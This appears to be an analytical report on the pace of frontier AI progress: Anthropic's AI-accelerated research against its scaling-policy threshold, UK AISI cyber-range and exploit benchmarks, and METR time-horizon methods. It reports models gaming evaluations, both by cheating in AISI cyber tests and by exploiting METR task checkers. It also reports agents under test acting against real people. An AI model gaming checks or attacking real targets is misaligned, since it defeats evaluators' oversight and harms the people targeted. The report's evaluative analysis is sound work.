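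Public models alone show a steadier trend. thezvi thinks the acceleration is real but grants that the public record fits a step up at Mythos with no other change in the rate. Before the new data came out, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offered some ordinary explanations for that step. Mythos might be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on ECI, so it might just have caught up. Or Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring future progress forward but could not continue at the same rate. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times more to use, which suggests a much larger model.

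The later models make a fluke less likely, and METR's finding on training compute is evidence against the third explanation. It is harder to rule out that Anthropic was catching up after a slow period, since the evaluators list unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025 as a reason their estimate could be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20% faster than its actual pace in those years, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of about 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

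Bot Mutiny reports a smaller acceleration, 1.4 times, when the calculation includes models from all developers, not only Anthropic's. To explain the difference, the evaluators suggest that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The 1.4 figure is probably the better starting point for estimating how fast AI as a whole is improving. But it may miss recent progress at other companies, because the evaluators had access to Anthropic's unreleased models and presumably not to its competitors'.

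AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's models are now close to the maximum on more and more of them. METR thinks focusing on such tasks could exaggerate the improvement in real work, but also that AECI has at times understated growth in real-world impact. Frontier agents did badly on the open-ended research questions in the Princeton experiment, which suggests that progress is slower on tasks without clear answers. Nobody has an index of comparable quality for those tasks.

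### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI has contributed. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that with AI, people try far more of the ideas that once went untested because coding them would have taken a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes the case that AI is behind the acceleration. It argues that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it has lasted this long. This argument is strong against a breakthrough, whose benefits usually run out, but weaker against hiring, since a company that keeps adding researchers faster than before could sustain a faster pace for years. The evaluators saw Anthropic's headcount data and could take this into account, but readers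 cannot do the same.

Spending on agents also makes it harder to attribute uplift to better AI. Agents run on chips, so a company can increase uplift partly by buying more agent time, just as it can run more experiments by buying more computing power. If Anthropic spent five times as much on agents this year, some of the apparent improvement in AI came from a bigger budget. The evaluators ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that does not rule out faster growth in Anthropic's other spending.

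If AI causes 80% of the acceleration and the overall rate of progress doubles, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old pace, because it accounts for 0.8 of the added 1.0. Applying the same share to the AECI estimate of 1.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Both inputs are very uncertain. With an 80% share, a total speedup of 1.3 implies about 1.2 from AI alone, and a total of 3 implies 2.6. If AI causes only slightly more than half of a doubling, the speedup from AI alone is about 1.5.

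### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.8 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic has promised to act when AI progress reaches a particular speed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Rodriguez explains that by the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

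In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) sets out the two conditions in the July 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that AI automation, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, explains this. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes from its findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

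Anthropic's statements have moved toward the threshold over the past few months. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

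In September, according to thezvi, Anthropic gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish then promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against the policy.

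Whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends on how one reads the conditions. As Cotra describes them, overall progress must double and AI must be a plausible explanation, and the evidence meets both conditions on METR's central estimate. If AI alone must double the pace, an estimate of 1.7 to 1.8 falls just short. Because the conditions use the word "expect", the company can also act on a forecast instead of waiting for a measurement.

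The best argument that Anthropic has not crossed the threshold is that the study may have used too slow a baseline. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while the study used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that was a slow period for the company, the ratio under the policy's definition is smaller than the study's. But the measured ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so it is unclear whether the company is above or below the threshold of 2. Because the threshold is meant to give early warning, this uncertainty is a reason to treat it as crossed.

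### Why self-reported uplift misleads

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model had raised their working speed about twelvefold. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output with Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought the true number was a bit lower.

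*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 METR trial that compared how long experienced open-source developers took to do their work with and without AI tools. They were 19% slower with AI but believed it had sped them up. The AI models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so we can infer little about current tools from the 19% figure. The trial still shows that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

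The evaluators tried to repeat the trial with newer models but could not finish it, because many developers depended on AI so much that they refused to work without it, which left no proper control group. METR (2026) reported that newer models seem to speed developers up materially, and that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest because some developers declined to take part or held back some of their tasks. If developers held back the tasks where they would most miss AI, the trial covered only the tasks where AI helps least. Bowley warns that some posts presented the abandoned study as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

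Surveys are easier to run than trials but less reliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by 3. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. This is hard to reconcile with a trial from about the same period in which AI slowed people down, although the trial involved different people and asked a different question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

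Also in May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report. METR thought the survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. Such acceleration seemed to be happening by October.

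The amount of code is a more objective measure, but it is no easier to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. In a simple model where coding accounts for a third of the result and nothing else changes, eight times the code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

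Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and he says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. The weak point is the assumption about quality. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025, and engineers who can generate code with little effort have little reason to keep it short.

### From twelvefold uplift to a doubling

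Even if the staff do work 12 times faster, overall progress might only double, because Amdahl's law limits the gains from faster coding for a company as it does for one researcher. If 55% of the research process became 12 times faster, the whole process would speed up by a factor of 1/(0.45 + 0.55/12), or 2.0. The other 45% would be mostly waiting, for example for training runs to finish.

This shows that the two numbers are compatible, but not much more, because any uplift above 2 would produce a doubling if it applied to the right share of the process. If the true uplift were 4, the share would have to be 67% instead of 55%, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the right value.

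The calculation also equates research speed with capability growth, although research is only one source of capability. Cotra accounts for this by working backward from the doubling. Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to supply all of the extra progress, so they have to grow more than twice as fast. If they used to provide half of all progress, their contribution has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, to double the total from 1 to 2. If they used to provide two thirds, it has to rise 2.5 times. Cotra estimates the required rise at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and how much of it is due to AI.

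Finding multipliers takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a standard economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, in which output is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of compute. To make output 2 to 3 times larger with the same compute, labor has to be 4 to 9 times larger. Cotra then raises the estimated uplift to about 10 because a company that moves faster uses up the easy ideas sooner, which makes new ones harder to find.

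That is close to the 12 that staff reported, but Cotra says that substantially more or less is plausible. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one number is an estimate with several uncertain steps and the other comes from an emoji poll, though it does show that the staff's number is not absurd. Cotra explains that a tenfold uplift is more like letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth far more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because a team loses much of its time to coordination.

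### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research even more. Cotra thinks naively extrapolating this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The important question is how much research would gain from further AI uplift, which depends on how well extra labor can substitute for experiments.

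That is the elasticity of substitution, for which Erdil and Barnett used a value of 0.7. When it is zero, labor can't make up for a shortage of experiments at all, which is essentially the assumption behind Amdahl's law. Cobb-Douglas assumes it is one. The table applies each assumption to a sixfold uplift (roughly what Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos 5), the twelvefold uplift of October, and an unlimited uplift. The first row uses the 55% share from above, and the other two give labor and experiments equal weight.

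| Assumption | Research speed at 6x uplift | At 12x | At unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, 55% of the process | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.2x |
| Elasticity of 0.7 | 2.1x | 2.5x | 5.0x |
| Cobb-Douglas | 2.4x | 3.5x | no limit |

If the first row is right, most of the acceleration that AI can provide has already happened. Making staff a hundred times faster would barely speed up the company's progress unless AI also took over the parts of the process that now take up the remaining time. If the last row is right, there is no such ceiling, though growing difficulty still works against the acceleration. The numbers available today are not enough to tell which row is right, because each row is consistent with a doubling of progress given plausible values for the other inputs.

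There is little direct evidence on bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

As Cotra notes, new ideas get harder to find. The number of human researchers is growing at about the same rate as before, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep progress at twice its old pace. If staff report ever larger gains while AECI growth stays near 1.9 times its old rate, the bottlenecks are probably real. If AECI growth keeps rising over the next few models, the acceleration is reinforcing itself.

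Neither result would be strong evidence of which jobs AI can do first, because AECI is a general index. If faster research improves models at every kind of task in the index, research and the rest of the economy's work are speeding up together, as the arrival-together hypothesis predicts. If most of the gain is in coding and research benchmarks, research is pulling ahead. Anthropic could show which is happening, without disclosing anything about its training methods, by publishing AECI growth separately for each group of benchmarks.

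## Autonomous vulnerability discovery and network attack

Outsiders can check offensive cyber capability more easily than they can check AI research inside companies, because an evaluator with access to a model can run the same simulated attack many times. Much of the published evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, often before their release.

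### The parts of an attack

Finding a weakness in software (vulnerability discovery) is a different skill from turning a known weakness into a working attack (exploit development). In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI warns against conflating them, because an attacker needs both and a model may be much better at one than the other.

A flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it, so finding one can create many potential victims. But defenders can search for flaws too, and attackers can't use the ones that defenders fix first. Exploits help attackers more than defenders, who mostly need them to confirm that a flaw is real. Moving through a network has usually taken skilled people hours or days per victim, which limits how many organizations a criminal group or a state can attack at once. If AI can do this part alone, the limit becomes the price of running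 the model. Tests of whole attacks, which include this step, are therefore the best evidence about large-scale harm.

### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI tests individual skills with its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks range from beginner to expert level. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

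AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* converts such results into a time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human expert time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by 5.9 in a year.

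Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than either rate predicted. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would take almost two years to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. But by May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and each of those tasks takes an expert at least eight hours. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time. AISI could not tell whether the two new models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

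The test is also nearly too easy for those models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't tell at what length they would start to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, those models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Recent models gain the most from a bigger token budget, so the published trend probably understates how fast models are improving. AISI reports in a later post that raising such limits changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

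The estimate depends on few models and few long tasks. The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, which is reassuring. But AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, and an error in those would affect the scores of all the strongest models. AISI's figure is also close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's results on software tasks, so cyber skill may simply be growing along with software skill.

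### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an organization that runs industrial equipment. AISI's newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

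| Range | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
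| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs give only a rough success rate. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview may be due to chance. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure because it counts partial progress. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and the earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22. The 12 successes in 12 Zero Energy runs suggest a true rate above 75%, though only on that one network.

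The two older ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already entered.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy to be harder, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has stronger security controls, and the designers did not plant a route for the model to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

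*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved the test in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one other run short.

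This result is more informative than another high score on a familiar test because AISI expected the range to last much longer, although it had designed the range and tracked cyber capabilities for three years. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarizes AISI's many caveats. AISI disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The range ran automated protection software, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September onward. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or legacy systems, so it differed a lot from most companies' networks.

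A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials, when AISI had meant them to break in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this starting position as "assumed compromise". The error probably does not explain the success, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time. But it means none of these three ranges has yet tested whether a model can get in from outside, as a real attacker must do first. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

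Other limits make the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the agent could improve the results, and it describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models may be able to do more than AISI saw, but an alert security team on a real network might still stop them.

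Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly wrote that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The magazine interprets the results as showing that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, which may be true, but AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models.

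A model can also score well by exploiting a fault in the test. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A completed run is therefore convincing only if someone has read the record of how the model completed it.

Autonomous attacks may arrive well before autonomous AI research. In October, OpenAI's agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. A month later, GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of 15 hours on Zero Energy and never failed. The figures aren't directly comparable, because agent running time is not the same as human working time and OpenAI's researchers send all kinds of requests, many of them probably vague. But part of the gap is probably because it is much easier to tell whether an attack has worked than whether research has.

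### Flaws in real software

Evaluators build cyber ranges themselves and may unknowingly make them easier than real systems, so several benchmarks use flaws from real programs. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single score, using the same approach as its general capabilities index. On this score, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

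ExploitBench, one of the harder benchmarks, contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a description of each flaw and is scored on how much control it gains with the standard protections switched on. In June, Epoch AI still counted ExploitBench among the tests with room for improvement. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, but it switches the standard protections off, and its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can give an attacker the control the test requires.

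Whole attacks were harder for AI models than single exploits, at least in June. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete an entire operation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Exploit scores alone would have overstated how close AI was to running an attack autonomously.

Both ExploitBench and ExploitGym describe the flaw to the model, so they don't measure discovery. To measure discovery, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations with access to Mythos Preview publicly recorded in their own software. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw.

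The organizations found these flaws in software that people use, so their findings are better evidence than a benchmark score. But the count doesn't show how much of the result came from a better model rather than more effort. Anthropic gave the organizations access through Project Glasswing, which included up to $100 million in model usage credits. A determined search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

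Results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support that suspicion. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and produced four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Perhaps curl had few flaws left. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. Those advantages are still useful in practice because people have to check each report.

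The evidence for later models comes mostly from companies that evaluate or sell them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes several previously unknown flaws that the model found and exploited in widely used software and mobile devices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did not find. Irregular is reporting the flaws privately to the companies responsible and has withheld the details because some flaws may still be present in working systems. Outsiders will be able to confirm the findings more easily once the companies publish fixes.

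*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026) reaches a much less favorable conclusion. It tested eight models on five realistic web applications containing 118 known flaws. Between 10% and 50% of the flaws the models reported were not real. Without access to the source code, the models found only 4% to 8% of the known flaws, or roughly five to nine. Some models also refused to continue in two or three out of five legitimate tests, which would lower their scores without showing a lack of skill.

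The paper argues for specialized security models, which is a reason to emphasize the failures of general ones. Its results suggest that part of the problem was how the researchers set up the general models, because agents that followed an established testing procedure found more than half of the flaws in each category. The findings also predate the Astra models. They are still a useful corrective, since finding every flaw in an application is a different task from finding one that can be exploited. An attacker needs only one way in, so the low coverage figures are more worrying for defenders who rely on AI than reassuring about attackers.

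None of these counts measures actual attacks. Recording more flaws improves security if organizations install the fixes quickly, but otherwise weakens it, because a published flaw also shows attackers what to look for. Determining which is happening would require data on how long organizations take to install a fix, how soon after publication the first attack arrives, and how many of the flaws attackers ever use. The NCSC now advises organizations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, based on a judgment about how fast attackers will become rather than a measurement of how fast they are now.

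### Company thresholds

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi, the rating means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed public access and introduced new internal controls before the release. In November, it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

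The company makes this judgment about its own product, but AISI said that the Zero Energy results support it for both models. AISI's assessment is a useful check because AISI does not sell the models and published its results three months after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra.

A Critical rating describes what a model can do, but how much of that ability the public can use depends on safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk, so the refusal rate alone does not show how well the safeguards work against a persistent attacker.

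The rating is also coarse. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra needed, at 40% of the cost, yet both have the same rating. The rating doesn't measure other kinds of work, and OpenAI would have given the same one to a model that was just as good at accounting as at cyber tasks. It can therefore help show whether cyber capabilities came before broader automation only when compared with a measure of ordinary work taken at the same time.

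Anthropic made a comparable decision in April, without using the same label, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its release caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that many comparisons of the two models used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the version Anthropic gave its partners clearly outscored GPT-5.5.

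### Outside the tests

In August, AISI disclosed that agents being tested had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents at different organizations. These incidents and the AI-assisted attacks on governments in 2026 show that models can act against real targets as well as simulated ones, but they don't show how often the models succeed or how much of an attack they can carry out alone.

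Safeguards are much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for cyber work when AISI tested it, with older closed models. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, roughly matched Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the ranges. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

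Haigh uses a lag of 4 to 6 months to predict that open models will match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. The prediction is reasonable but uncertain, because the models that GLM-5.2 matched came before the jump in ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring. AISI warns that its comparison does not show whether open models will repeat that jump. If they do, developers will no longer be able to prevent people from using those abilities by restricting access.

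Defenders can use the same models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that in under three weeks frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which experts look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. But only one of the benchmarks that Epoch AI collected focuses on defense, so the public evidence tracks attackers' abilities much more closely than defenders'. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, which would show whether the newest models can succeed when someone is trying to stop them.

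## Task length by domain

Scores on a hacking test and an accounting test have no common unit, so they can't be used to tell which ability is further along. The time horizon, which AISI uses for its cyber tasks, provides a common unit in hours of skilled human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a METR paper, proposed the measure and defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. With a horizon for every kind of paid work, researchers could rank the domains and count the months between them. So far, they have good horizons for software, partial ones for cyber and AI research, and almost nothing current for the rest.

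### How METR calculates a horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR pays people to do it and times them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, describes these people as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow worker than the arithmetic mean. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

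The model then attempts every task six times, using software that lets it run commands, and a program checks the result. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × ln(*h* / *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β measures how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer.

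METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to all its tasks, but these two points are enough to recover it. Using 16 hours for the 50% horizon, the curve's slope β is ln(4)/ln(5.16), or about 0.845, where 4 is the odds of success at 80% and 5.16 is the ratio of the two horizons. At 99% success, the odds are 99 to 1, and ln(99)/β is 5.44, so the task has to be about 230 times shorter than 16 hours, or roughly 4 minutes. The same curve gives 71 minutes at 90% and 29 minutes at 95%.

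The 4-minute estimate for the 99% horizon is much less certain than the 3-hour estimate for the 80% horizon. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the same model 4 hours at 80%, which would raise the 99% horizon to about 10 minutes. The 16-hour figure for the 50% horizon is also only a lower bound. If the true figure were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would put the 99% horizon below 2 minutes, although a model that is better at long tasks is surely no worse at short ones. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend on how many tasks were broken. If one task in fifty had a faulty checker, no model could reach 99% at any length. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. At one doubling every four months, a 99% horizon of 4 minutes would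 take a little over two years to reach eight hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

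Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the program that checks it. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. Their decision can change the horizon substantially. Suppose a model attempts a typical eight-hour task six times, solving it honestly twice, cheating twice and failing twice. It scores 67% if cheating counts as success, 50% if the evaluators discard the cheating runs and 33% if cheating counts as failure. With the slope above, these scores give horizons of about 18, 8 and 3.5 hours. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, but it is the safer rule for judging whether the work would get done.

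### Longer task suites and changing doubling times

METR's first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. Sixty-six took people 30 seconds or less. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. On that suite, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

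In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, under half the earlier figure. But within weeks METR described the new suite as "nearly saturated", because the best models could complete most of its tasks.

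As with AISI's cyber suite, the best models fail too few tasks for the upper end of the curve to be estimated precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

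Harder tasks are expensive to make. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's replacement task suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. If METR estimated those lengths instead of timing people, the human times are least certain for the longest tasks, which now matter most.

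The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. That is longer than the January figure of 89 days and close to the roughly four months AISI calculated from METR's earlier data. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 160-hour one, about a month of work, takes 3.3 doublings. That is 10 months at the January rate, 12 at the new one and 23 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

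The update also tested judgment in areas where no program can check the answer. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. They design evaluations professionally, so they are good judges of this, though the press summary may have reduced a scale with several grades to useful or useless. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so this is direct evidence that models with long time horizons on software tasks still do poorly at some AI research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the weakness on open-ended tasks.

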